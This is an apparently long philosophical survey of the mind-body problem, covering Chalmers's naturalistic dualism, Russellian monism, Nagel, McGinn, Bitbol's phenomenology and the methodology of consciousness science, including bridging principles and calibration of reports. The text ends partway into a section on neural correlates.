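Chalmers finds it incredible that someone paying attention could fail to notice their experience change from red to blue, so he rejects the assumption in the first step. He grants that the scenario involves no contradiction, and compares it to the idea that the world began five minutes ago.

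Someone who thinks that only living tissue can be conscious can reply that the system's organisation forces it to go on believing, falsely, that nothing has changed. Chalmers expects that few people would still doubt the principle once patients with artificial neurons swore that everything looked the same. But he recognises that they would swear this whether or not the principle was true, so their testimony can't settle the matter. The principle rests on how strange the alternative seems. Yet it also implies that if the citizens of China copied the organisation of a brain finely enough, they would together have its experiences, which seems strange too.

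Chalmers wants both principles to follow from something simpler. The philosopher William Seager thought it odd that laws should connect experience with complicated organisation, and Chalmers agrees that basic laws of that kind would be as odd as basic laws about telephones. His candidate for the simpler basis is information in the engineer Claude Shannon's sense. A set of states carries such information if the differences between them can be transmitted along some causal path. Chalmers suggests that this information, or some of it, has a physical aspect and an experiential one, though he considers the idea more likely wrong than right.

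### Whether this is like physics

Chalmers's best reason for the comparison with physics is that explanation by basic laws always leaves a gap. If someone asks why pressing a button on the remote turned the television on, an engineer can describe the circuits and the signal between them. But the description ends with laws of electromagnetism that, as far as anyone knows, could have been different. If a basic law also connects brains with experiences, it is no surprise that people can't see why the two go together. A dualist can therefore explain the explanatory gap, which most identity theorists don't try to do.

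Unlike the basic properties in physics, experience seems to occur only in animals with fairly elaborate nervous systems, a difference that troubled Smart and Levine. Dualists can make the laws simple, as Chalmers does by linking experience to information, but then experience may occur almost everywhere. Chalmers allows that a thermostat might have a very simple experience. Dualists can instead restrict the laws to special kinds of information, but this makes the laws more complicated and harder to accept as basic.

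The evidence also differs, because physicists can measure both the masses and the force, while only the subject has direct access to E. Chalmers replies that everyone has plenty of data from their own experience and gets more from other people's reports. He argues that researchers can then choose among theories by simplicity and fit with other knowledge, though he concedes that some speculation will always remain.

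The most important difference between Chalmers's laws and the laws of electric charge is in what they predict. Accepting electric charge let physicists predict movements that a purely mechanical theory could not. Chalmers's laws are supposed to supplement physics without interfering with it, so adding them changes no prediction about how any object moves, including the mouth of a person saying "it hurts".

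### Useless experiences or gaps in physics

If causal closure holds and pain is not physical, pain seems to have no causal role. Dualists can accept this, as epiphenomenalists do, or they can hold, as interactionists do, that experiences affect the brain and that physical causes alone are therefore sometimes not enough to produce what happens there.

Chalmers defends epiphenomenalism up to a point. People think that pain moves the hand because the movement regularly follows the pain. An epiphenomenalist can explain this regularity by saying that a brain process causes both. Chalmers also answers the objection that a useless property could never have evolved. He argues that natural selection favours certain brain processes and that the psychophysical laws ensure that experiences come with them.

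The philosopher Richard Warner objects that producing an experience would have to use up some physical quantity, contrary to the conservation laws. Chalmers sees no reason why it must, since a physical condition could be enough for an experience to occur without losing any such quantity.

Talk about experience is a harder case. If pain has no effects, it plays no part in making people say they are in pain, and they would say it even if they felt nothing. Some philosophers conclude that epiphenomenalists can't claim to know about their own pains. Chalmers replies that this knowledge doesn't depend on causation, because an experience can be part of the very belief a person has about it. This may preserve people's knowledge of their own experiences, but a scientist listening to them has only their words, which on this view the pain did not help cause. The scientist would have to learn the laws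 linking brain and experience from his or her own case and assume that they hold for everyone else.

Chalmers thinks epiphenomenalism has no fatal flaw but gives an inelegant picture of nature, with experience "dangling" from physical processes. Interactionists avoid this by denying causal closure. The evidence from neurophysiology is a problem for them, but some physicists and philosophers have looked for an opening in quantum mechanics. In its usual form, the theory describes an unmeasured system by a wave function that covers many possible results, and measurement "collapses" the wave function to a single result. Physicists disagree about what counts as a measurement and whether collapse happens at all. The physicist Henry Stapp proposed that conscious experience causes collapse, which would give experience a physical effect.

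Chalmers takes the idea that consciousness collapses the wave function more seriously than most philosophers do, although he says he usually prefers Hugh Everett's interpretation, in which the wave function never collapses. His main objection is that interactionism doesn't solve the problem it was meant to solve. In Stapp's proposal, a physical state P leads to an experience E, and E collapses the wave function. But one can describe a world in which P collapses it directly, without any experience, and everybody behaves exactly as they do here. The same difficulty applies to the psychons proposed by the neuroscientist John Eccles, which are mental units that act on the brain. A physicist could record everything psychons do without mentioning that they are experiences.

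Interactionists have a good answer, which is that a psychon consists of experience, so without experience nothing would be left to act on the brain. But Chalmers points out that a philosopher who accepts causal closure can say the same about ordinary matter.

### What physicists leave out about matter

A physicist who says that one body has more mass than another means, roughly, that it is harder to accelerate and attracts other bodies more strongly. Charge is also a matter of how things push and pull one another. Bertrand Russell concluded that physicists have equations for how things change but no account of what it is that changes, and that "as to this, physics is silent". Russellian monists think that this silence leaves room for experience. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Russellian Monism*, they combine three claims:

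- Physicists describe only the structure of the world and how that structure changes.
- Something underlies the structure, as the roundness of a ball underlies its tendency to roll.
- Whatever underlies the structure also bears on consciousness, and perhaps partly makes it up.

Philosophers have disputed all of these claims. One objection is that physicists describe shape, which seems to belong to a ball in itself. Russellian monists reply that a ball's roundness amounts to spatial relations among its parts, so it is structure too. Other philosophers accept the claim about physics but think that the world is nothing but structure. Chalmers finds it odd that there should be so much causation and nothing to do the causing, but he doesn't claim to have shown that the idea is incoherent.

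The last claim has the least direct support, since matter might have an inner nature that has nothing to do with pain. Russellian monists make it because it would solve two problems, by giving matter an inner nature and giving experience a place in the world. It would also let experience have physical effects without violating causal closure. When a ball rolls because it is round, its roundness and its tendency to roll do not compete as causes. If experience is related to the forces in the brain as roundness is to the tendency to roll, then pain helps to move the hand without leaving gaps in the physicist's equations.

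Russellian monists differ about what the inner properties are. Panpsychists take them to be experiences, so on their view even an electron has some experience, however simple. Others, whom Chalmers calls panprotopsychists, think the inner properties are not experiences but make up experiences when combined in the right way. Neutral monists say these properties are neither mental nor physical, and that both the mental and the physical depend on them.

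Lee's (2025) doctoral thesis, *Rethinking the Motivation for Russellian Panpsychism*, defends the panpsychist version as a better solution than physicalism. The view promises the main advantage of dualism, treating experience as real and irreducible, without dualism's difficulty with causation. Lee acknowledges that the view has problems of its own.

### How small experiences could make a large one

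The best-known problem for these accounts is the combination problem, which is to explain how many small experiences could make up a single larger one. If electrons have experiences, a brain contains an enormous number of experiences, but its owner has one experience at a time, of a whole scene. In the nineteenth century, William James imagined twelve people, each thinking as hard as possible of one word of a twelve-word sentence. However close together they stand, nobody is thinking of the whole sentence.

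Russellian monists can't simply say that a new, unified experience appears when electrons form a brain. If that experience were something beyond the electrons' small experiences, it would need its own laws, and the problem of what it causes would return. The large experience therefore has to consist of the small ones, as a wall consists of bricks. Nagasawa, in *A Panpsychist Dead End*, notes that many people regard this constitutive version as the most promising form of panpsychism, and then raises a new challenge to it.

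The combination problem has several parts. One is to explain how a few kinds of basic experience could produce every colour, smell and pain. Another is to explain why experience seems smooth when the brain consists of separate particles. The most serious is subject-summing, the problem of how multiple subjects could combine into one.

*Quantum Panprotopsychism and the Structure and Subject-Summing Combination Problem* (2025) is the latest substantial attempt at an answer. Its main idea is that the problem comes from assuming that the properties of a whole always depend on those of its parts, which is true in classical physics but false in quantum mechanics. Describing n classical switches, each on or off, takes n values. Describing n quantum particles with two basic states each generally takes 2ⁿ numbers (over a quadrillion for 50 particles), because the particles can have joint states that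 no list of their separate states captures. The paper builds on earlier work that uses these joint states to address the variety and smoothness of experience, and turns to subject-summing.

The joint state of two particles is a better comparison for minds than a wall, because it is a physical example of a whole that is more than its separate parts. But such a state in a laboratory is not obviously a subject, so a further principle would have to connect joint states with subjects. It also matters whether large joint states last long enough in a warm brain. Bitbol describes a dispute on this point about an earlier quantum theory of consciousness. The physicist Max Tegmark calculated that the states the theory needed would vanish far too quickly to match experiences, which last at least 25 milliseconds. The theory's defenders replied that the timing was much less certain than he supposed.

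Other philosophers reject small subjects. In *The Combination Problem*, Turner describes a debate between Sam Coleman and Kevin Morris. Coleman argues that panpsychists can't solve the combination problem and turns to panqualityism, the view that matter has qualities, such as redness, that nobody need be experiencing. Morris replies that panpsychists may still solve it. Coleman doesn't have to explain how small subjects combine, but he does have to explain how a quality that nobody is experiencing comes to be experienced. This looks very much like the original question about pain.

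### Explaining experience by more experience

Bitbol thinks that Chalmers and the panpsychist philosopher Galen Strawson argue in a circle. They set out to find where experience comes from in the physical world. Physicists describe only relations, so Chalmers and Strawson look for a property of matter that is not a relation. The only such property anyone is acquainted with is experience, so they attribute experience, or something modelled on it, to matter, and then use it to explain experience. Immanuel Kant had made a similar point about Leibniz, who gave all his basic substances perceptions because he knew of no other inner state to give them.

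If the aim is to explain why there is any experience at all, Bitbol is right about panpsychism. He adds that it is no easier to understand why an atom should have a simple experience than why a brain should have a complicated one. But panpsychists needn't have this aim. A chemist can explain a crystal's weight by the weights of its atoms without arguing in a circle, even though this doesn't explain why anything has weight. Similarly, panpsychists can take the simplest experiences as basic and use them to explain ours. This would be a good explanation if they could solve the combination problem, though they would openly be presupposing experience.

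Neutral monists can avoid the circle because the properties they take as basic are not experiences. Bitbol does not accept this view either. He discusses the version he associates with Spinoza, in which mind and matter are two sides of one underlying stuff. Since this stuff is supposed to be neither mental nor material, he thinks there can be no positive evidence for it, even in principle. Neutral monists therefore face the opposite difficulty, that nobody has any idea what the stuff they propose is.

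They could reply that scientists often begin with an idea almost as empty. When physicists first proposed electromagnetic fields, they could say little about what a field was, apart from the effects it would explain. The proposal gained content and evidence as it explained more.

### Nagel's missing concept

In *The Psychophysical Nexus* (2002), Thomas Nagel agrees with dualists that experience is real and that nobody can derive it from physical facts as currently conceived. But he thinks that adding experience to the brain as an extra property names the mystery without explaining it. Because the mind depends on the brain in such detail, he takes the connection to be necessary, as water is necessarily H2O.

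He illustrates the kind of change he has in mind with fire. People always knew that a fire soon goes out in a small airtight container. With their ordinary ideas of fire and air, this was just a reliable fact, and they could easily imagine the fire continuing to burn. Chemists then discovered that fire is rapid oxidation and that air contains oxygen. Burning uses up the free oxygen in the container, so the fire must go out. The connection had always been necessary, but nobody could see this without better concepts.

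Nagel compares our present concepts of pain and brain states to the concepts of fire and air before chemistry. He thinks we could see how pain and brain states are connected only through a third concept, of something neither merely mental nor merely physical. The nature of that thing would have to entail both that it is a sensation and that it is a brain state.

Nagel wants something like the theory that a gas consists of moving molecules. When a gas in a sealed container gets hotter, its pressure rises, and the same motion of the molecules accounts for both the temperature and the pressure. A concept that merely covers two things isn't enough. "Ham sandwich" covers ham and bread without showing that bread can't exist without ham, and a dualist could define a human being as a body plus a soul. A theory of X would also have to predict previously unnoticed connections between brains and experiences,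 which is how it could meet Bitbol's complaint about evidence.

Nagel starts from patients in whom surgeons have cut the connection between the two halves of the brain. Each half then seems to support its own consciousness, although in an intact brain they support only one. He infers that an ordinary mind has parts that are both mental and physical. He conjectures that the division may go much further down, to processes that nobody could imagine from the inside and that would not be tiny subjects. He says that panpsychism is "dualism all the way down", because it attaches an experience to each physical thing, while his view is "monism all the way down". For a similar reason he resists Russell's theory, which seems to him too close to reducing the physical to the mental.

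Nagel describes clearly what a solution would have to do, but he has no candidate for X and calls the project a utopian dream. His reason for believing that X exists is also open to question, because he infers a necessary connection between mind and brain from the mind's close dependence on the brain, and a dualist's basic law would produce the same dependence. The history of science favours Nagel, since reliable connections between complicated things have often turned out to follow from their nature. Chalmers would answer that in those cases scientists had only structure and function to explain.

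### McGinn on what human minds can grasp

Colin McGinn agrees with Nagel that there is a hidden connection, but doubts that anyone will ever find it. In *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?* (1989), he borrows Noam Chomsky's distinction between problems, which human minds are equipped to solve, and mysteries, which they are not. Everyone accepts that perception has such limits, since no species can perceive every property, and McGinn thinks that concepts have them too. A mind is "cognitively closed" to a property if its ways of forming concepts could never lead it to grasp that property.

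He argues that some natural property of the brain accounts for consciousness, and that human beings cannot understand it. We can observe our experiences by introspection and brain cells by examining a brain, but neither method reveals what connects them. If he is right, the connection would seem miraculous to us without being so, and we would mistake our failure to see a necessary link for the absence of one.

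*Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* (2017) is a critique of this argument. Its main objection is that people may be able to find a correct theory of something even if they can't feel that they understand it. Physicists use quantum mechanics with great success, though many say they can't picture what it describes. If a theory of consciousness were like that, McGinn would be wrong to say that nobody could reach it. But people might then use it much as they would use Chalmers's basic laws, to predict experiences without seeing why they occur.

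Chalmers raises a different difficulty, about what the hidden property could be. If it is a matter of structure and function, even a mind clever enough to grasp it would face the usual question of why it should come with experience. The only way to escape that question would be to say that experience is nothing more than structure and function, which McGinn wanted to avoid. If the property is something else, physicists' descriptions leave it out, and McGinn has become a kind of Russellian monist. Some Russellian monists already call the inner properties of matter "inscrutables" because they know almost nothing about them except what these properties are supposed to explain.

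## Whether explaining consciousness already presupposes it

Dualists, Russellian monists and McGinn disagree about what connects brains with experiences, but they all start from the physical world and ask how experience fits into it. Phenomenologists think this is the wrong place to start. Edmund Husserl, who founded phenomenology in the early twentieth century, argued that people arrive at the objects of science through experience, so it is absurd to try to explain experience in terms of those objects. The neuroscientist Francisco Varela and the philosopher Michel Bitbol developed the idea with modern brain research in mind. If they are right, no physical account could explain E (step 5 of the argument) because someone who has E must first pick it out (step 4). Step 4 would then be more than a remark about how researchers collect data.

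### Separating temperature from felt warmth

Bitbol's best example is the history of thermometry. People once hardly distinguished heat and temperature from the feeling of hotness, and "pressure" was little more than a name for strain on the skin. They had their sensations, and they had noticed many things about hot and cold materials, such as that liquids expand when heated. Bitbol describes how experimenters turned this into physics:

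1. They put a liquid in a tube and used the points at which water freezes and boils to mark a scale beside it. With the scale they could put any two temperatures in order, whereas touch often leaves people unsure which of two things is hotter.
2. When the scale and the hand disagreed, they came to trust the scale. Reading a scale is also an experience, but one on which observers easily agree.
3. They distinguished heat from temperature. The change in a body's heat is its heat capacity multiplied by the change in its temperature (ΔQ = C × ΔT).
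4. They used these quantities to explain why touch misleads people. How hot a thing feels depends on the heat passing between it and the skin, and on the state of the person's body.

After that, physicists treated reports of felt warmth as merely subjective. Someone can truthfully say "I feel hot" in a room at 5°C, but the thermometer shows they are wrong if they say the room is hotter than the boiling point of alcohol. Bitbol stresses that this division did not exist when people judged temperature by touch. "This liquid is hot" was then a claim that others could dispute like any other. In his view, dualists turn a division between two sorts of statement into a division between two sorts of thing. He thinks reductionists take the low standing of the subjective statements as a sign that experience depends on whatever the objective ones describe.

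Lipton noted that physicists could identify heat with molecular motion only because they first set the sensation aside. Bitbol thinks all objective knowledge comes about in this way. His argument is roughly this:

1. People obtain objective knowledge by removing from experience whatever they cannot agree on.
2. What they keep is structure, meaning relations that hold for every observer.
3. How an experience feels is among the things they remove.
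4. So nobody can derive how an experience feels from objective knowledge.

The method works so well, he says, that scientists forget where they began and try to explain experience by "one of its structural residues".

Bitbol finds the same pattern in research on colour. Physicists first linked colours to wavelengths of light, but the match was imperfect, because different mixtures of wavelengths can look the same. Physiologists then discovered the three types of cone, colour-sensitive cells in the first visual area of the cortex, and finally areas further along the visual pathway whose activity follows perceived colour more closely, even when the daylight changes. Each step improved the match, but none brought anyone closer to seeing why the activity should come with an experience of red. Bitbol compares researchers who expect the next discovery to explain this with someone who hopes to reach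 the horizon by walking far enough.

This is a plausible account of why physics lacks felt qualities, but it doesn't show that nobody could recover them. A map that leaves out the heights of hills may still show the rivers, and a reader can work out from them which way the land slopes. Besides removing things from experience, scientists add things nobody has felt or seen, such as molecules and invisible light, and they sometimes return to what they set aside. By the end of the history Bitbol tells, physicists could explain why a metal railing feels colder than a wooden bench at the same temperature. Bitbol would reply that this explains only how sensations of warmth vary, not why warmth feels like anything. That is true, but the conclusion then depends on whether facts about feeling could ever follow from facts about structure, which the history of thermometry doesn't settle.

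### Varela's proposal to drop the question

Husserl has another reason for giving experience priority. A person sees a table from one side at a time and expects it to have a back. Later experience may show that it has none, or that there was never a table there. But while a later experience can replace a pain, it can't show that the pain did not occur. Husserl adds that nobody can claim that anything exists without already having experiences. Bitbol concludes that it would be very strange if something so certain in itself could come from objects that people know only through their relations to other things.

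Certainty is a weak basis for that conclusion, because a person can be certain that they have hiccups and still want to know what causes them.

In *Neurophenomenology*, Varela agrees with Chalmers that first-hand experience is irreducible, but denies that any "extra ingredient" in nature could close the gap between experience and the brain. He instead proposes that researchers train people to observe and describe their experiences as carefully as neuroscientists record brains, and then use the descriptions and the recordings to correct and refine each other. Bitbol mentions research on anticipating epileptic seizures as an example. Descriptions of experience can help researchers notice patterns of brain activity that they had overlooked, and brain recordings can prompt people to describe their experiences in new ways.

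Stewart (2019), a critic of the programme, objects in *Neurophenomenology, Enaction, and Autopoïesis* that correlating careful descriptions with brain states only aggravates what Chalmers calls the hard problem, the question of why brain processes come with experience. This seems right, since a more detailed list of correlations leaves more pairings to explain. But Varela didn't intend the correlations to answer that question. In *The Tangled Dialectic of Body and Consciousness*, Bitbol (2021) says that every explanation has lived experience as its background condition, and asks how anyone could then treat experience as something to be explained. On this view, the hard problem disappears once researchers see that they have presupposed experience all along.

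### Four ways of presupposing consciousness

Whether explaining consciousness presupposes it depends on what "presupposing" means. An account can include consciousness as the thing to be explained, as evidence, as a condition of knowing anything, or as a premise of the explanation.

Every explanation presupposes that the thing it is meant to explain exists. Seismologists who explain earthquakes assume that earthquakes occur. Integrated information theorists begin by listing features of experience, which is no more circular than a seismologist beginning with a description of a tremor. Illusionists think there are no felt qualities to explain, but they object that such accounts explain something unreal, not that the accounts are circular.

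Using a thing as evidence is also harmless in itself. Physiologists use their eyes to study vision. In the seventeenth century the French physicist Edme Mariotte, who had dissected eyes, noticed that the optic nerve leaves the eye to one side of its centre. He tested whether people can see with that spot and found that they can't. He needed his eyes for this discovery, but the explanation of the blind spot involves only the nerve and the lack of light-sensitive cells there. Bitbol calls experience the blind spot of objective knowledge. The comparison is odd for his purpose, because people used their sight to discover the blind spot in the eye.

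Linguists need language to explain how language began, much as anyone explaining consciousness needs to be conscious if consciousness is a condition of knowing anything. If needing a thing for inquiry put it beyond explanation, nobody could explain language, or life, since biologists must be alive to study it. A theory of the origin of language would be circular, however, if it supposed that the first speakers agreed on what their words would mean, because they would have needed words to do so.

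That theory would fail because it presupposes language. Molière made the same mistake famous in a play in which a candidate for a medical degree explains that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", or power to cause sleep. An account of consciousness is circular if it assumes what it is meant to explain, so whether a premise is allowed depends on the question. The account of why nothing looks reddish green can assume that certain signals go with reddish experiences, but an account of why there are any experiences would be circular if it assumed this.

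In asking how experience could be something to explain, Bitbol treats a condition of explaining as if it were a premise of the explanation. Researchers have to be conscious to explain anything, but it doesn't follow that their explanations must contain the claim that someone is conscious. So step 5 doesn't follow from step 4 merely because every scientist has experiences. It could still follow if the evidence about E introduced a premise about E that the explanation relied on.

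### Bridging principles

A neuroscientist can record the activity of every cell in a region and still not know whether the person felt anything, because the recording contains only electrical and chemical changes. Chalmers (1998), in *On the Search for the Neural Correlate of Consciousness*, imagines a consciousness meter that would make the search straightforward, since researchers could point it at a subject while scanning the brain. Because no such meter exists, they need what he calls bridging principles, rules for inferring from what a system does whether it is conscious and what it is conscious of. Researchers have to adopt these principles before the experiments, because they have no independent way of detecting consciousness to test them against.

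The usual principle is that people are conscious of what they say they are conscious of. Almost everybody accepts this, but it doesn't cover animals. Nikos Logothetis and his colleagues studied monkeys whose two eyes saw different images, as in Tong's experiment with the face and the house, and trained them to press bars to indicate which image they saw. To infer anything about a monkey's experience from this, Chalmers suggests, one needs a broader principle. He extends to animals his principle that people are conscious of whatever information they can use directly to control their behaviour, and calls such information globally available. He then reconstructs the reasoning behind the search for neural correlates:

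1. Information is conscious if and only if it is globally available. (bridging principle)
2. Information is globally available if and only if neural process N occurs. (experiment)
3. So information is conscious if and only if N occurs.

Researchers using this method will find only mechanisms of global availability, because that is what they are looking for. Chalmers thinks this template fits many of the twenty proposed correlates he had listed, which range from 40-hertz oscillations in the cortex to quantum effects inside neurons. He expects neuroscientists to explain global availability completely within a century or two. But he points out that the method "assumes a relation between availability and consciousness", and so can't explain that relation.

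The five-step argument has some force here. The reasoning is a respectable way to find N, but anyone who presented line 3 as an explanation of why there is experience would be relying on line 1, which already connects experience with a function. Identity theorists and mechanists need not do this. They can use line 3 as evidence and give other reasons, such as simplicity, for thinking that the experience is N. They can't, however, claim that the experiments alone led from brain activity to experience.

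The choice of principle also affects which process counts as the correlate. People with blindsight, a condition caused by damage to the first visual area, can often point to a light or name its position while denying that they see it. Researchers who go by what people report would count the activity that guides the pointing as unconscious, while those who go by what people can respond to would count it as conscious, even with the same recordings. Chalmers sides with the first group by requiring direct availability, which he thinks blindsight lacks, but this requirement does not follow from the recordings.

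Gamez (2014), in *The measurement of consciousness*, suggests that scientists should write their assumptions down and present their results as true given those assumptions. He proposes four:

- The normally functioning adult human brain is a system that goes with consciousness.
- In our universe, physically identical brains have identical experiences.
- During an experiment, what people report varies with what they experience.
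- During an experiment, people are able to report all of their experiences.

Gamez admits that researchers can check reports against one another but can't ultimately check them against experience. He assumes that people can report all of their consciousness because "ghostly ecosystems of unreportable consciousnesses" would ruin every comparison between conscious and unconscious states. This assumption also excludes Semir Zeki and Andreas Bartels's proposal that many small consciousnesses exist throughout the brain. Their proposal may be wrong, but experiments that depend on the assumption can't show that it is.

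Anaesthesia gives some reason to doubt the assumption. Bitbol describes volunteers who received increasing doses of a drug. They first lost some of their sensitivity to pain, but could still talk and remember everything. At higher doses they answered questions but couldn't recall doing so afterwards, and at still higher doses they stopped responding, although events during the anaesthesia influenced their later behaviour. Under another class of drugs, some patients pressed a lever to report pain and later remembered nothing. Researchers relying on memory would have counted those patients as unconscious. It is much harder to find out whether some people feel something when they can no longer press a lever.

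Errors are possible even with subjects who are wide awake. Michel (2017), in *Methodological Artefacts in Consciousness Science*, points out that experimenters correlate measurements of the brain with reports, never brain states with experiences directly. In one common method, they flash a picture about 50 milliseconds before a second image that masks it, so that the subject sees the picture on some trials and not on others. They then compare brain activity on the two kinds of trial. Suppose that introspection, by which subjects find out what they experienced, requires activity in the prefrontal cortex. That activity will appear whenever subjects report seeing the picture, even if it contributes nothing to seeing it. Michel calls such a result a methodological artefact.

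Michel recommends comparing these results with experiments in which subjects report nothing. If activity disappears when nobody has to report, and other studies link it to introspection, it is probably an artefact. This is a sensible precaution, but it still relies on bridging principles. Researchers in these experiments must infer experience from some other sign, such as eye movements, and they trust the sign because it has matched reports in the past. Michel also notes that subjects may keep introspecting even when nobody asks them to.

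### Calibrating a measure without an independent check

The philosopher Elizabeth Irvine argues that researchers can't calibrate reports of experience the way a grocer calibrates a scale with a standard weight. Because they regard introspection as the only way to investigate experience, they have nothing to compare it with and no clear way to tell when people make mistakes. The philosopher Alvin Goldman adds that finding a brain process that matches people's reports won't help, because researchers would first have to know that the process is an accurate sign of consciousness.

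Michel, in *Calibration in Consciousness Science*, replies that a measure need not be accurate to help correct another, as early thermometry shows. The first experimenters compared thermoscopes, which show changes in temperature without a numerical scale, with their own sensations. They knew that sensations are sometimes wrong, but had no reason to doubt them in most ordinary cases. The thermoscopes gained some credibility by agreeing with sensation in those cases.

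The experimenters could also tell that sensation fails in some cases. Someone who moves one hand from warm water and the other from cold into the same lukewarm water feels it as both hot and cold. People assume that water in a bucket can't be both at once, so something is wrong with the sensations. The thermoscope gave no such contradictory results, so it was as good as the hand where the hand was trustworthy and better elsewhere. The historian and philosopher of science Hasok Chang calls this kind of progress epistemic iteration. *Explanation, Understanding, and the Methodological Problem in Consciousness Science* (Mckilliam, 2025) quotes his description of stages of knowledge, "each building on the preceding one", that people create without assured foundations.

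Michel thinks researchers can treat performance and report in the same way. Suppose a subject has to say whether a faint picture appeared on a screen. Let H be the proportion of trials with a picture on which the subject says yes, and F the proportion of trials without one on which the subject says yes anyway. Psychologists measure performance by

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where z turns a proportion into a number of standard deviations above or below the middle of a bell curve. A bold subject might say yes on 93% of trials with a picture and 31% of those without, and a cautious one on 69% and 7%. Both have a d′ of about 2. They can tell the two kinds of trial apart equally well, although someone who only counted how often each says yes would think that the bold subject saw more.

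Performance counts as evidence of consciousness on the principle that the better people see something, the more likely they are to be conscious of it. Michel considers this principle plausible but not infallible. If large pictures of squirrels appear on a screen for three seconds at a time, and someone presses a button for every one, nobody would doubt that the person saw them. Reports count as evidence on a second principle, that people can usually tell whether they are conscious of something. Performance and reports conflict in blindsight, where patients perform well while denying that they see. So a method that uses reports and agrees with performance in the easy cases is as good as performance in those cases and better for blindsight.

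Michel accepts that nobody has completed this calibration and that reports have faults. For example, people who are unsure tend to say that they saw nothing, though researchers have developed ways to reduce the effect of this caution. He claims that consciousness doesn't present a special obstacle, since most measuring instruments were difficult to calibrate.

### Where the comparison with thermometers breaks down

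Mckilliam agrees with Michel that researchers can detect errors in introspection, but thinks the comparison with thermometers doesn't address the sceptics' worry. In *Detecting Introspective Errors in Consciousness Science*, he points out that in the bucket example the other hand, not the thermoscope, corrects the first. Patients with blindsight don't contradict themselves in this way, because they consistently say that they see nothing. Researchers also can't appeal to a rule that one thing can't be in two states at once, because the same stimulus may produce different experiences in different people, or in the same person at different times.

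One worry, which he calls the primacy worry, is that people treat good performance as a sign of consciousness because they notice that they can use what they themselves consciously see. If performance gets its authority as a measure from introspection, it is not obvious how it could overrule introspection. Another worry is that the choice between conflicting measures may be arbitrary. If two equally reliable friends disagree about whether it is raining, and there is no other evidence, the reasonable response is to suspend judgement. Sometimes there is other evidence, as with Anton syndrome. These patients have lost most of their sight through brain damage but insist that they can see, describing scenes they have made up, and everyone discounts their reports. Researchers disagree about blindsight, however. The philosopher Ian Phillips thinks that blindsight patients have faint conscious vision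 and are too cautious to report it, while Michel and the neuroscientist Hakwan Lau defend the usual view that their vision is unconscious.

Mckilliam proposes asking what best explains all the evidence, and his main example is mental imagery. When people see a green grid with one eye and a red grid with the other, they are more likely to see the green one first if they imagined it beforehand. People who say they have no mental images show almost none of this effect. Their skin also shows a weaker fear response than other people's when they read frightening stories, and their pupils don't respond to the brightness of what they try to imagine. A single kind of processing that underlies both the images and these effects would explain why they go together. If somebody reported vivid images but showed none of the effects, and the experiments weren't at fault, the best conclusion might be that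 the person was mistaken. The evidence is mixed, since one study found that people with very weak imagery still take longer to rotate an object in their minds the further they have to turn it.

This answers the primacy worry, because a measure that people first trusted for its agreement with introspection can still provide the best reason to reject a particular report. But Mckilliam doubts that repeated correction will always lead researchers to the same place. Temperature is one thing. Near consciousness there are several, including global availability, the brain's monitoring of itself and perceptual processing, and they overlap. He illustrates the danger with Newton's method for finding where a curve crosses zero. One guesses a point x and improves the guess by the rule

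new x = x − f(x) / f′(x)

where f′(x) is the slope of the curve at x. For the curve f(x) = x² − 4, a first guess of 1 leads to 2.5, then 2.05, then almost exactly 2. A first guess of −1 leads just as reliably to −2. Likewise, researchers who trust reports most may arrive at global availability or self-monitoring, and those who trust performance most may arrive at perceptual processing. Each group would find that its results kept improving.

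The comparison also fails at a point that recalls Bitbol's history. Thermometer readings can be used to correct what people say about water but not what they say about how it feels, so the person who feels hot at 5°C is not wrong about the feeling. Mckilliam shows that consciousness researchers can overrule particular reports, but Lipton's dilemma applies to measurement too, and they can't set all reports aside. Calibration can therefore make a bridging principle more accurate, but not unnecessary. Even the hypothesis about imagery is that one kind of processing produces certain effects and also feels like something. A mechanism could explain the effects, but the feeling is assumed as part of the hypothesis.

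### The order of knowing and the order of being

None of this troubles a naturalist, who takes natural science as the best guide to what exists. The order in which people learn about things can differ from the order in which those things depend on one another. A doctor learns of an infection from a fever, but the infection causes the fever. In the same way, people may know about brains only through experience, although experience depends on brains. The naturalist can add that the physical universe existed long before anyone was conscious of it.

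Bitbol anticipated this reply in *Science as if situation mattered* (2002), where he describes philosophers who regard experience as only "our path" to an objective reality. He thinks this attitude leads them to dismiss experience, to reduce it to something easier to describe, or to treat it as one more object, as dualists do. That may explain their views, but it doesn't show that the attitude is wrong.

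Bitbol later answers more directly that nobody has ever compared an experience with an object that no one experiences. When people decide that a stick in water only looks bent, they compare how it looks with how it feels, or with how it looks when they take it out. So when naturalists distinguish how things are known from how they are, they draw that distinction within experience. For Bitbol, experience and the brain depend on each other in different ways. Experiences correlate with events in the brain, but the brain as an object of study is something that scientists put together out of carefully selected experiences.

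He illustrates this with a Klein bottle, a closed surface whose inside and outside are continuous, so that an ant can walk from one to the other without crossing an edge. Someone looking at the bottle from a distance can describe its whole shape, but the ant has to work it out from its own path. Philosophers who describe mind and matter as two sides of one thing imagine they are looking at the bottle from a distance, but Bitbol thinks everyone is in the ant's position with respect to consciousness.

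He is right that nobody can check their view of the world from outside all experience. But a distinction drawn within experience need not be about experience. Historians make their claims about the Battle of Hastings in the present, using present documents, but the battle took place in 1066. Similarly, conscious people rely on their experiences when they claim that stars existed before anyone was conscious, and the claim may still be true.

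To turn the priority of experience into an objection to the naturalist, Bitbol would have to say that nothing exists independently of experience, or at least that brains don't, and he does not say this. In 2008 he says his arguments are not strong enough to show that experience is the basis of what exists, and he claims only that it comes first in method and in people's lives. In 2021 he moves closer to a metaphysics, borrowing Maurice Merleau-Ponty's idea of describing what it is like to be instead of describing beings from a distance. But in *Author's Response* (2021), his reply to commentators, he says this metaphysics serves as a therapy and a guide, "not as a picture". If experience comes first only in method, the brain may still produce it, constitute it or be identical with it.

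The naturalist has not won the argument either. The order in which we come to know things can differ from the order in which they depend on each other, but this shows only that experience might depend on the brain. To show that it does, and how, researchers have to change what happens in a brain and find out what happens to the experience.

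## Whether experiments can tell identity from causation

When researchers change brain activity and experience changes with it, they have good evidence that the two are connected. Identity theorists and naturalistic dualists both accept this evidence and think it fits their view. Whether a further experiment could decide between these views, and so show what lies behind the correlation, depends partly on what researchers count as the neural correlate of an experience.

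### What counts as a neural correlate

In the full definition he proposed in 2000, Chalmers describes a neural correlate of consciousness as a minimal neural system N that meets two requirements. Its states map onto states of consciousness, and as long as certain conditions, which he calls C, hold, N's being in one of those states is sufficient for the person to be in the conscious state it maps onto.

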